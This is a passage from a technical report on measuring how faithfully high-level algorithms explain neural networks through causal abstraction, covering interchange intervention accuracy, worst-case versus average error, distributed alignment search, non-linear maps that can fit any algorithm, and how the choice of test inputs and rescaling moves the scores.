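To say how far off such a model is, they first need a distance between two states of the high-level model. They then compare the two results that exact abstraction requires to be equal: the translated effect of an intervention on the low-level model L, and the effect of the translated intervention on the high-level model H. The distance between the models is the largest gap between the two:

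d(L, H) = max over i and u of dist( τ(L(u, i)), H(u′, ω(i)) )

Here i is a permitted intervention and u is a context, meaning the values of everything outside the model. For a neural network, we can treat the input as the context. The function τ translates states and ω translates interventions. The high-level context u′ is the translation of u, and if several translations are possible, we use the one that makes d smallest. H is an approximate abstraction of L to degree α if d(L, H) is at most α. If α is zero, the abstraction is exact.

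Most of the work in this definition is done by dist, and Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave it open. They say the choice depends on the application. Suppose a model's variables include gender and height. A researcher who doesn't care about wrong predictions of gender can give that variable a weight of zero, while another researcher gives zero weight to height. (A weight of zero allows two different states to be at distance zero, which their own definition of a metric forbids, but the point is clear enough.)

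The choice of weights can completely change the result, as it does for the constructed network. The natural translation maps U = 1 to P = 1 and U = 0 to P = 0. If we set U and P to the same number, the outputs always match, because both models then compute "that number or C". The only mismatch occurs without an intervention on U, when the input 1, 1, 1 makes U = 0 and P = 1. The distance is therefore 1 if the internal variable has full weight, but 0 if only the output has weight, in which case the algorithm counts as an exact abstraction.

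IIA also compares only outputs, but it detects the mismatch because an interchange intervention sets U and P to the values each has on the source, rather than using a fixed translation between them. When the source is 1, 1, 1, the network gets a 0 and the algorithm gets a 1. The swap therefore jointly tests whether U and P take corresponding values on the same inputs and whether the rest of each model uses those values in the same way.

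No translation of U's values would work here. When researchers use interchange interventions, they normally build the translation by running both models on each input and recording which values occur together. In the constructed network, U = 0 occurs with P = 0 on the input 0, 0, 0 and with P = 1 on the input 1, 1, 1. As Geiger and colleagues point out, exact causal abstraction fails when one internal state corresponds to two values like this. We can still compute IIA, because the swaps don't require us to interpret U = 0.

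Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object to choosing a distance at all. A researcher would have to weight the high-level variables by importance before knowing whether they are any good. Anyone who knows enough about a model's intended use to pick the right distance could instead check directly whether the model does that job. They prefer a measure from information theory that compares probability distributions and needs no such weights.

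These objections seem weaker for neural networks than for, say, climate models. The phenomenon being explained determines which outputs matter, and IIA compares only those outputs, so researchers don't have to rank the internal variables. They still have to decide when two outputs count as the same, which is a choice of distance on a smaller scale.

### Explaining in stages

Scientists often simplify a system a little and then describe the simplified version at a higher level. To get the ideal gas law, for example, we can pretend that molecules collide without friction and then replace their kinetic energy with temperature. Beckers and colleagues asked what happens to the error when one of the two steps is exact and the other is approximate.

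The bound on the total error depends on whether the approximation comes before or after the exact abstraction. If the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, and we then replace it with another algorithm that is never off by more than α, the total error is at most α. If we first replace the network with a simpler one that is never off by more than α, and then find an exact abstraction of the simpler network, the total error is at most kα. Here k is the largest ratio of the distance between two translated states to the distance between the low-level states they came from, so it measures how much the translation can magnify an error.

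This factor can be large in a neural network. The pair-matching network from the beginning of the report outputs 0 for "yes" and 0.01 or more for "no". A simplified copy that outputs 0 where the original outputs 0.01 is off by only 0.01, but it gives the opposite answer. If opposite answers are at distance 1, then k is at least 100.

Interpretability researchers face this problem whenever they study a replacement for part of a network, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured how badly such replacements can fail in the language model GPT-2 by searching for inputs that make them fail and proving upper limits on the failure. For the autoencoder at layer 1, the largest difference in any activation was below 1 on average, and the original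 model's own activations shift by as much under such inputs. In later layers, both the failures found and the proven limits grew, arguably so much that the replacements no longer support a meaningful interpretation. Because the failures found also grew, the trend isn't just a result of loose proofs.

Some approximate abstractions can't be split into an approximation and an exact abstraction that we could examine separately. Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample with three low-level variables, a, b and c, and a high-level model that records only whether a equals b and whether b equals c. According to the high-level model, both equalities always hold, but interventions on a or b break them. To make the high-level model exactly right, we would have to change the low-level rules so that setting a makes b match it and setting b makes a match it. Each variable would then depend on the other,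 which the theory doesn't allow.

When an alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, there is always a low-level model with the same variables, but different rules, that the high-level model describes exactly. For the constructed network, we only have to change U's rule to A∧B. This theorem holds however large α is, so the existence of such a model doesn't show that the real network is close to it. Keeping the network and changing only the algorithm's rules to get an exact match is sometimes impossible, even with separate groups.

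When both steps are approximate, some error measures give a total error larger than the sum of the steps' errors. Rischel and Weichwald describe a model in which two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and the next removes the influence of the first. They measure the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With both air conditioners at setting 100, the errors of the two steps are 0.22 and 0.39, but the error of the final model against the original is 1.52, more than twice their sum. The original predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, and the final model predicts it in 0.01%. With Rischel and Weichwald's own measure, the total error never exceeds the sum of the steps'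 errors. It gives 0.2 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 for the whole.

A simple rate of mismatch, such as the one behind IIA, has the same property. If the network and the algorithm disagree on some intervention, then either the network disagrees with the intermediate model or the intermediate model disagrees with the algorithm. So the overall rate of mismatch can't exceed the sum of the two rates, and two stages with an IIA of 95% each guarantee at least 90% overall. This guarantee requires the second stage to test the interventions that the first stage's interventions translate into, in the same proportions, so it doesn't cover two high scores from separate studies with different test inputs. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves a similar additive limit for an averaged error, under a similar condition.

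### From the worst case to the average

The largest mismatch is often not what people want to know. Beckers and colleagues say themselves that the whole point of an abstraction is often to exclude rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F isn't thinking of superheating one corner and freezing the rest, even if the average comes out right. They therefore add three softer measures for cases where we know how probable each context is:

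- Average the mismatch over contexts, and report the result for the worst intervention.
- Find the probability that the mismatch is at least some serious size β, and again report it for the worst intervention. Smaller errors then don't count, however common they are.
- Average over contexts and also over the different low-level ways of carrying out one high-level intervention, giving more weight to the likelier ways. Report the result for the worst high-level intervention.

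Each of these still has a worst case in it somewhere. The 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction* turns that into a choice too. In the general form that Geiger and colleagues give there, a researcher chooses a function Sim that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution 𝒫 over interventions, and a statistic S that boils the comparisons down to one number:

score = S over i drawn from 𝒫 of Sim( τ(L under i), H under ω(i) )

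H is then an approximate abstraction of L if the score is above a threshold η. The 2019 measure uses a distance for Sim and the maximum for S, so a lower score is better. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) also uses a distance but averages it, so η = 0 means an exact fit. A reader who sees "η-approximate" in a paper therefore has to check whether higher or lower scores are better.

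IIA is the special case of the general form in which Sim is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ, 𝒫 gives every pair of base and source the same probability, and S is the expected value. The score is then the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes an IIA of α as approximate abstraction "α-on-average". Several other measures fit the same form, including differences between the probabilities that a network and its explanation assign to an answer.

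We can apply all of this to the 64 swaps in the constructed example. The mismatch for each swap is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they match. The base serves as the context, and the source determines the intervention. The 2019 definitions weren't written for interchange interventions, so the first three rows of the table adapt them.

| How to sum up the 64 mismatches | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Largest over all bases and sources | 1 |
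| Average over bases, for the worst source | 0.5 |
| Average over bases and over all sources that give P the same value, for the worse value of P | 0.25 |
| Average over all bases and sources (1 − IIA) | 0.0625 |

In the second row, the worst source is 1, 1, 1, which fails with four of the eight bases. In the third row, two sources set P to 1, and four of their sixteen pairings with the bases fail.

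The top row shows a mismatch of 1, the largest possible. An algorithm that got all 64 swaps wrong would get the same result. The bottom row shows an IIA of 93.75%. Both rows use the same network, algorithm, alignment and tests.

When outputs can only be right or wrong, the largest mismatch is always 0 or 1, so the worst-case measure shows only whether there is any failure, which is the old all-or-nothing question. It becomes a useful scale only when outputs can be more or less wrong, as probabilities and temperatures can.

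The average has the opposite weakness, since it can describe a kind of error that never occurs. Geiger and colleagues work out an example that amounts to comparing the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. The two differ by 10 if there is a carry and are equal otherwise. The average error is 4.5, but no single sum is off by that amount. Similarly, the algorithm's IIA is 93.75% in the constructed network because it is exactly right about seven sources and wrong half the time about the eighth, not because it is slightly wrong about every swap. *Bucketing the Good Apples* makes the general criticism that IIA is a useful overall summary but doesn't show where the failures are.

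This happens with real explanations too. Earlier work had mostly checked that circuits match the model on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) took three published circuits and looked for the inputs on which each one's output differed most from the whole model's. Two of them, one for choosing between "Mary" and "John" and one for completing code documentation, failed to behave like the model on some ordinary inputs from those tasks. The original "Mary" and "John" study was especially likely to miss such failures because it averaged the circuit's scores and the model's scores over many sentences before comparing them. A circuit that was too confident on some sentences and not confident enough on others could therefore still appear faithful.

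Even so, the average is more practical because researchers can estimate it from a sample. A few hundred random swaps give a decent estimate of IIA whether or not they include the worst one, but the largest mismatch in a sample only shows that the true maximum is at least that large. Someone who tried 20 random swaps on the constructed network would miss all four failures more than a fifth of the time, and would then report a perfect fit. To assess the worst case, researchers have to search for it deliberately or prove a limit on it, as the studies of circuits and replacements did.

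Measuring worst-case error doesn't necessarily favor more informative explanations, either. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) measures error by the worst intervention, and gives an example in which a candidate model has an error of about 0.385 while a trivial model that carries no information has a lower error.

An average supports a prediction about a randomly chosen intervention. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the higher the IIA, the more justified we are in reasoning about the algorithm instead of the network. That is reasonable if the interventions we care about resemble the ones in the test. A high IIA is much less reassuring if we care about one particular input, or if somebody is choosing inputs to cause trouble.

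The disagreement between minimal and complete explanations returns in the choice of statistic. In the constructed network U depends on C, and the algorithm leaves that dependence out. The omission raises the average error by 6.25 percentage points, so a researcher who accepts a 10% error rate can allow it. A researcher who uses the worst case instead can't allow it at any tolerance below 1. The two could agree about all 64 results and still disagree about whether the explanation should mention the dependence. Geiger and colleagues don't try to settle this in general, but say that the right measure depends on the situation, and that for safety we might need a perfectly faithful explanation on some kinds of input and a much less faithful one on others.

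## Choosing how the algorithm maps onto the network

The constructed network had a single hidden unit, so that was the only place to look for the algorithm's internal variable. A layer of a real network can have thousands of units, and a researcher can pair a variable with one unit, a group of units, or a quantity calculated from the whole layer. Each choice is a different alignment and can give a different IIA. An IIA therefore measures how well an algorithm explains the network under a particular alignment, and the best IIA a search finds depends on which alignments the researcher allowed.

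The difference can be large. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues tested a small trained network against the pair-comparing algorithm. Alignments that gave each variable its own group of units reached at most 73%, while those that could mix the units reached 100%.

### Rotating a layer

The same paper has a tiny network that shows why mixing helps. Like the earlier "p and q" network, it takes two inputs that are 0 or 1 (here x₁ and x₂) and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden units:

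h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. If we pair h₁ with a variable that stores x₁, and h₂ with one that stores x₂, two of the 32 possible swaps fail, again because each unit mixes both inputs.

But if we plot h₁ and h₂ as a point on a plane, that point is (x₁, x₂) rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate it back, its coordinates are x₁ and x₂. We can then swap one coordinate, rotate the point forward by 20 degrees, and let the network continue. All 32 swaps now succeed, although we haven't changed any weights.

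In a real layer, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that the paper introduced, finds one by training:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many of its dimensions each variable of the algorithm gets. A layer of 16 units has 16 dimensions, and a variable might get eight.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer, written as a matrix.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
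4. In the rotated base, replace the coordinates that belong to the variable with those from the source. The directions that these coordinates measure form the variable's subspace.
5. Rotate the result back and let the remaining layers run.
6. Carry out the matching interchange intervention on the algorithm and note its answer.
7. Adjust the matrix slightly, so that the network gives that answer a higher probability.
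8. Repeat with many other bases and sources. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout, and only the rotation changes.

Researchers then compute IIA in the usual way. Because the search trains the rotation to increase agreement with the algorithm, a high IIA shows only that some permitted rotation produces that agreement.

With rotations, scores still differed between algorithms and between layers. The network in the 2023 experiment compared pairs of random vectors (lists of numbers) and had three hidden layers. With 16 units per layer and eight dimensions per variable, the pair-comparing algorithm scored 100% in the first layer, 57% in the second and 50% (chance) in the third. An algorithm that just stores the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step scored at most 55% in any layer. These figures are the best of three training runs, measured on the data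 used to train the rotation.

A perfect score doesn't guarantee that a subspace stores the variable it was matched to. Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to a version of BERT trained on the inference task from the 2020 study, and found a subspace that scored 100% for the relation between the two differing words. Inside it, they found a smaller subspace that scored up to 98% for the identity of the first word alone. So the larger subspace apparently stored the two words, and scored perfectly because swapping both words also swaps their relation. The same check on the pair-matching network scored about 51%, which suggests that this network stores "same" or "different" rather than the objects themselves.

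### An early application to a larger model

DAS required researchers to try different numbers of dimensions by hand. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made the number trainable as well, and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which was large for such a study at the time. They asked Alpaca to say "yes" only if a price lay between two amounts, which it did correctly 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly.

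| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 85% or more | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 85% or more | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the bounds | about 72% | about 60% |
| The two bounds, as a single interval | about 72% | about 60% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against the bounds. The results favour the algorithms in the top two rows over the others, including the midpoint algorithm, but they don't show which of those two is better. The algorithm with two variables covers more of the computation, and the one with a single variable is smaller, so choosing between them still means weighing completeness against minimality.

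The random rotations show how well a swap does without any training, but not how well a trained rotation could do on a network that can't solve the task. The rotation matrix for one layer of Alpaca contains 16.8 million numbers, which gives training a lot of freedom to fit the data.

### Why an unrestricted map can fit anything

DAS allows only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Any map will do if it is reversible, so that researchers can translate the activations, make the swap, and translate back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow all such maps, then any network that solves a task has a perfect alignment with any algorithm for that task. The theorem needs five assumptions:

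- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of all finite texts and of all digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
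- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a dimension of its own, in the right order, with at least one dimension to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

To follow the proof, suppose we give every state a layer can reach its own code number. This is possible because a real number can take more values than there are states to label. The map rewrites the state with code b as the pair (b, b), so each coordinate alone identifies the whole state. We can then look up the value the algorithm's variable should have from just one coordinate.

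Now we swap that coordinate from the source (s, s) into the base (b, b), which gives (s, b). No input produces this mixed pair unless s and b are the same, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. We choose activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer for this swap. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. A tiny change to them leaves the answer the same, so there are infinitely many, enough for every mixed pair to have its own.

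The finished map is in effect a lookup table that lists the algorithm's output for every possible swap. A table with different entries would give a quite different algorithm a perfect score. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model memorises its data without learning anything general.

The assumption that the network loses no information is the most likely to fail. The hand-built pair-matching network violates it, since the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both set every hidden unit to zero. No map can recover x₁ from those zeros, so an algorithm that stores x₁ can't get a perfect score under any alignment with the hidden units. Transformers are the kind of network behind most language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with randomly chosen initial weights loses no information, if we ignore rounding. They also checked 1.28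 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

### Training the maps

The theorem doesn't show whether training can find such a map, or whether a map that fits some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and tested them on new swaps. The simplest maps paired variables with whole units, the next were rotations, and the most complex were reversible neural networks of up to ten layers.

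On the pair-matching task, rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, as they had in 2023. Non-linear maps scored close to 100% in every layer, but they also scored above 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

A more direct test used networks that the researchers had trained to implement a known algorithm. Each input was three pairs of objects, and the correct answer was "true" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair matched. Two algorithms give the correct answer on every input. And-Or-And checks whether the left and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and right pairs both match, and returns "true" if either check succeeds. And-Or checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether at least one outer pair matches, and returns "true" if both checks succeed. The table gives approximate scores for the layer at which the researchers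 trained the algorithm into the network.

| Algorithm trained into the network | Algorithm tested | IIA with a rotation | IIA with a non-linear map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 75% | nearly 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 65% | 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, and non-linear maps hid almost all of the difference.

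The language-model experiments used the "Mary" and "John" task and four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with non-linear maps the algorithm scored 100% on all four before training, when their weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map the algorithm scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. With rotations, its score rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task.

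On the trained pair-matching network, the algorithm that only stores the first object stayed near 50% accuracy even with non-linear maps, although, by the theorem, a perfect map exists. A map trained on 1.28 million swaps never got more than 55% of those same swaps right, while one trained on only 1,000 got more than 99% of them right, presumably by memorising them. The obstacle seems to be that training has pushed together states that a map must separate to recover the first object. In the network's third layer, some inputs that agree on both comparisons were only about 0.0003 apart, while inputs that disagree on at least one were never closer than about 0.015 on average.

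So the theorem describes a limit that real maps reach in some cases but not others. We can learn very little from a powerful map's success, but its failure may be informative, since it suggests that the network has made the information hard to get at.

### Complexity against accuracy

Sutter and colleagues argue that these results pose a dilemma. If we allow only rotations, we assume that networks store information along straight directions in a layer (the linear representation hypothesis), and we will miss anything stored in another form. If we allow more complex maps, the scores of right and wrong algorithms rise together, and we have no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to believe the hypothesis.

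Probing, an older method, raised the same problem. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Critics worried that a complex probe might learn the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers proposed several remedies, including measuring how much a probe could memorise, but never agreed on one. The experiments on untrained models show that interchange interventions have the same problem once the map is complex enough, although they seemed to avoid it by testing what the network does with the information.

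Linear maps are a reasonable default for language models, but the evidence for them isn't conclusive. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way. They also wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model, though that may be partly because most researchers search with linear maps.

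Rotations can overfit too. In the 2023 study, DAS had no success with small untrained pair-matching networks, but its score rose as the hidden layer became many times larger than the input. A larger layer has more random structure that a rotation can fit. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task themselves.

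An explanation includes the map that connects the algorithm to the model, so an algorithm with one variable isn't a minimal explanation if the map is an eight-layer neural network. A perfect score also doesn't show that the algorithm is complete, because the map may supply whatever the algorithm leaves out.

### Many explanations with a perfect score

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, studies networks small enough to list the possible explanations and test each one. Its main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler steps can be combined in several ways to compute this. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input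 is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

Starting from the network, the researchers found 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logical step, such as "and" or "or", that fit its activations. They found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. Starting instead from just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

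As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. The true counts for circuits are higher, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

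These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can store a value in one layer and pass it to the next, or hold two copies. In either case, both explanations are true. Two different algorithms with perfect scores are a more serious problem, because they disagree about which intermediate steps the network takes.

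It is also unclear how far the result carries over to large models. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, so richer tasks may leave fewer explanations to choose from. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

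We therefore shouldn't speak of "the" minimal explanation of a network without showing that there is only one. If several circuits can each do the task alone, the minimality norm allows us to leave out any of them as long as another stays, and gives no reason to prefer one. Choosing the smallest doesn't help much, because size couldn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also reasonably ask why one extra unit should be enough to dismiss a completely different algorithm.

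### Control and generalisation

Some researchers answer that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one, as long as it is useful. This came up in a dispute about the subspaces that DAS finds. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping a subspace can change a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway, a route through the network that is normally inactive, so that the subspace appears to hold a variable that the model really handles elsewhere. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues answered that these "interpretability illusions" may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that they depend on what one means by a cause. Wu's group also argued that the subspaces still let researchers predict and control the model, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which treats the dispute as resolved once both sides state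 what they want from an explanation. That seems right for someone who only wants control, but someone who wants to know how the model normally reaches its answer still has reason to worry about dormant pathways. (Atticus Geiger was an author on both sides.)

In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues make a similar reply to the triviality theorem. They argue that its proof shows how to control a network in terms people understand. For any suitable algorithm, the proof describes changes to the activations that have the effect of setting one of the algorithm's variables and leaving the others alone. On a popular view of causal explanation, a good explanation provides just this sort of control. If we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour, they find it hard to see what more we could ask for.

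But they also recognise that some of these mappings seem wrong. Their example is a circuit that stores whether the first pair matches, then computes the answer in one step from all four inputs. It never calculates whether the second pair matches, but we can recover this by comparing the stored value with the answer, so the circuit has a perfect mapping to the pair-comparing algorithm. The interventions are awkward, though, because making the circuit act as if the first pair matched requires setting the stored value to 1 and also rewiring the final step to ignore the first pair.

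They argue that generalisation is missing. We usually see only a small sample of what a system does, and we want an explanation that lets us predict what it will do next. Suppose a child passes the pair-matching test with shapes and faces. If she really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also pass with arrows, provided she can tell "up" from "down". This prediction is reliable only if the stored values are "native" to the way she works, so that a new kind of object sets them correctly. Geiger and colleagues think this could justify a preference for linear maps, and they cite evidence that variables found with such maps help predict a language model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

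One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this reply well. In the main "Mary" and "John" experiment, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When they tested the maps on new names, they could no longer find a working alignment for the untrained model, even with a complex map. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and the linear one did reasonably well. The perfect scores on untrained models had apparently depended on the particular names.

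The pair-matching results are less favourable. The objects were random vectors, so nearly every test used objects that weren't in the map's training data, yet an untrained network still scored above 80%. The map had probably learned a general rule for comparing vectors, which also works on new ones. Similarly, And-Or's near-perfect score on a network trained to use And-Or-And came from swaps that the map wasn't trained on. Testing on new data can therefore show that a map has memorised its answers, but not that it has learned to do the task itself.

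Geiger and colleagues could reply that they asked instead for the explanation to predict the network's own behaviour. An untrained network has no ability to predict, so it fails this test whatever its IIA. But And-Or and And-Or-And give the same answer to every input, so a correct prediction of the answer supports both equally. To tell them apart, we would need to look at the mistakes the network makes on unfamiliar inputs, or at how it adapts to a new task. "Native" also has no exact definition yet, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between, say, brains and artificial networks. Their reply gives a good reason to prefer some maps to others, but it doesn't specify which maps an assessor should accept.

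### What to fix and report

Since no theory settles which maps to allow, researchers should choose them before they see any scores, and report the choice along with the result. An assessor needs four pieces of information:

- The class of maps, and a reason to think that the network stores information in a form these maps can read. It is better still to report scores for whole units, rotations and non-linear maps side by side. In the networks with a known algorithm, the gap between right and wrong showed up with rotations and almost disappeared with non-linear maps.
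- The size of the map and of the search. This includes the number of dimensions per variable, the number of trained values in the map, and how many layers and training runs the researchers tried before picking the best. In the 2023 pair-matching study, going from one dimension per variable to eight raised the score from 88% to 100%.
- The score on held-out data, meaning inputs that played no part in training the map. These should differ in content as well as in wording. New sentences with the same old names weren't enough to expose the maps on untrained language models.
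- The score on an untrained network of the same design, with the same kind of map, the same amount of training and the same held-out data. If that network also reaches 100%, a score of 100% on the trained one is no evidence for the algorithm.

Running the search on the untrained network tests how well the map can fit the algorithm without training. The researchers should also run the same search on the trained network for at least one other algorithm that solves the task, because the first test doesn't check whether the map would fit that algorithm equally well.

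## Choosing test inputs and reading the score

The score also depends on which pairs of base and source are tested. The constructed network outputs U∨C, while the algorithm outputs P∨C, and the network's IIA was 93.75% on all 64 pairs. Testing only some of those pairs can give a score anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### Recounting the 64 pairs

The score is 0% on a test set of just the four failing pairs. It is 100% on a test set whose sources all have C = 0, because that set leaves out the source 1, 1, 1. A researcher could easily build the second set by accident, for example by generating every source from a template that leaves C at 0.

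The network and the algorithm always agree on half of the 64 pairs, because when the base has C = 1, both output 1 whatever values the swap gives to U and P. On the other 32 pairs, where the base has C = 0, they agree 28 times, or 87.5%.

Many of those 32 swaps still test very little. For example, with the base 0, 0, 0 and the source 0, 1, 0, P is 0 on both inputs, so the algorithm predicts no change in the output. The algorithm predicts a changed output for only 12 of the 64 pairs. The swap turns P from 0 to 1 in six of these and from 1 to 0 in the other six. The network makes the predicted change in nine of the 12, or 75%.

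Now suppose a researcher pairs P with a unit that has no effect on the output at all. No swap changes the network's answer, which is just what the algorithm predicts for the other 52 pairs. This useless alignment scores 52 out of 64, or 81.25%. (The "p and q" network also scored 81.25%, but that is a coincidence, since both of its units affect the answer.)

| Test pairs | Number | IIA with U | IIA with a unit that has no effect |
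| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 64 | 93.75% | 81.25% |
| Base has C = 0 | 32 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Algorithm predicts a changed output | 12 | 75% | 0% |
| Algorithm predicts the same output | 52 | 98.1% | 100% |

In the last row, U does slightly worse than a unit that does nothing. It fails there only when the base is 1, 1, 0 and the source is 1, 1, 1. The output should stay at 1, but the swap changes it to 0.

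The same problem affects other tests that compare outcomes with and without a change. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI models simulate a software service whose history someone has edited. A simulator that ignores the edit scores 100% where the edit makes no difference and 0% where it does, so the benchmark scores the two kinds of cases separately. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) counts a failure only when a model changes its answer and doesn't mention why. If answers rarely change, nearly every model scores well, so the paper also reports the result for changed answers alone. Researchers who report IIA could easily add a separate score for cases where the change affects the outcome.

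When a swap fails, the network may keep its old answer or switch to a wrong one, and it helps to count these separately. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), none of 384 swaps in a model that handles images and text gave the predicted answer, though the swaps had some effect. A score of 0% can therefore mean that the site is irrelevant or that it does something else, and only the rate of changed answers distinguishes these cases.

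How source and base inputs are paired seems to matter much less for training an alignment than for testing one. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) trained a method related to DAS on the language model Gemma 2 2B and shuffled the pairs while keeping the same inputs. Shuffling lowered the score by 0.07 or 1.34 percentage points, depending on what the researchers trained the swapped model to output.

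### Rescaling between a floor and a ceiling

One response is to rescale IIA so that a useless alignment gets 0 and the best possible one gets 1:

rescaled score = (IIA − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the constructed network, the rescaled score is (93.75 − 81.25) / (100 − 81.25), or two thirds. The unit with no effect fails 12 times and U fails four times, so U has two thirds fewer failures. Leaving out the 32 pairs that can't fail doesn't change the score, which is an advantage over plain IIA. But the score still depends on the mix of pairs, and on the 12 pairs with a predicted change it is 75%.

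Rescaling assumes that we have picked the right floor. A useless alignment might have no effect, or it might push every output to the same value. The algorithm predicts an output of 1 for 40 of the 64 pairs, so a swap that always produced a 1 would score 62.5%. Using 62.5% as the floor raises the rescaled score from two thirds to five sixths.

Wu and colleagues coloured the charts in their Alpaca study by rescaled IIA, but the caption gives two different floors, the score of a random rotation and the score for always giving the most common answer. The score of a random rotation also differed between algorithms, because it depends on how often a swap should change the answer.

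The Alpaca study also ran the search on an untrained network with the same design, which could not do the task at all. The search found alignments that scored up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). Some of these alignments made "yes" or "no" more likely without distinguishing between them, and the search could also find directions that favoured "dog" and "give". The score fell to 0% on the study's robustness checks, which varied the inputs and instructions.

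The ceiling is also hard to choose. Wu and colleagues used Alpaca's 85% accuracy on the task as theirs, but one algorithm's best IIA was 90%, which rescales to more than 1. Even on 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, where its accuracy was zero, IIA reached 71%. Swaps can evidently put a model in a better state than it reaches by itself. Testing only inputs that the model answers correctly makes 100% a more sensible ceiling, but the explanation then no longer has to account for the model's mistakes.

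A score also depends on the intervention, even when it has a fixed floor and ceiling. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, scored a different kind of explanation, a list of the most important words in a model's input. They kept the listed words, removed the rest, and measured how much of the model's confidence remained, with an empty input as 0 and the full input as 1. For a film review with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the listed words, 79% remained when they deleted the other words, but only 39% when they replaced them with words from other reviews. They also compared explanations with random lists of the same length. In five of 28 comparisons, switching between deletion and replacement changed whether the explanation met their threshold for positive evidence.

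### Finding where an explanation fails

*Bucketing the Good Apples* uses a graph to locate failures that an average score doesn't show. Each point is an input that the network answers correctly, and a line joins two points if swaps between those inputs succeed in both directions for every internal variable. The density of the graph is the share of possible lines that are present.

The constructed network has eight inputs, with 28 possible lines between them. Four are missing, all between (1, 1, 1) and an input with C = 0, so the density is 86%. If we remove (1, 1, 1), all the remaining inputs are joined to each other, so we can trace the whole problem to that one input.

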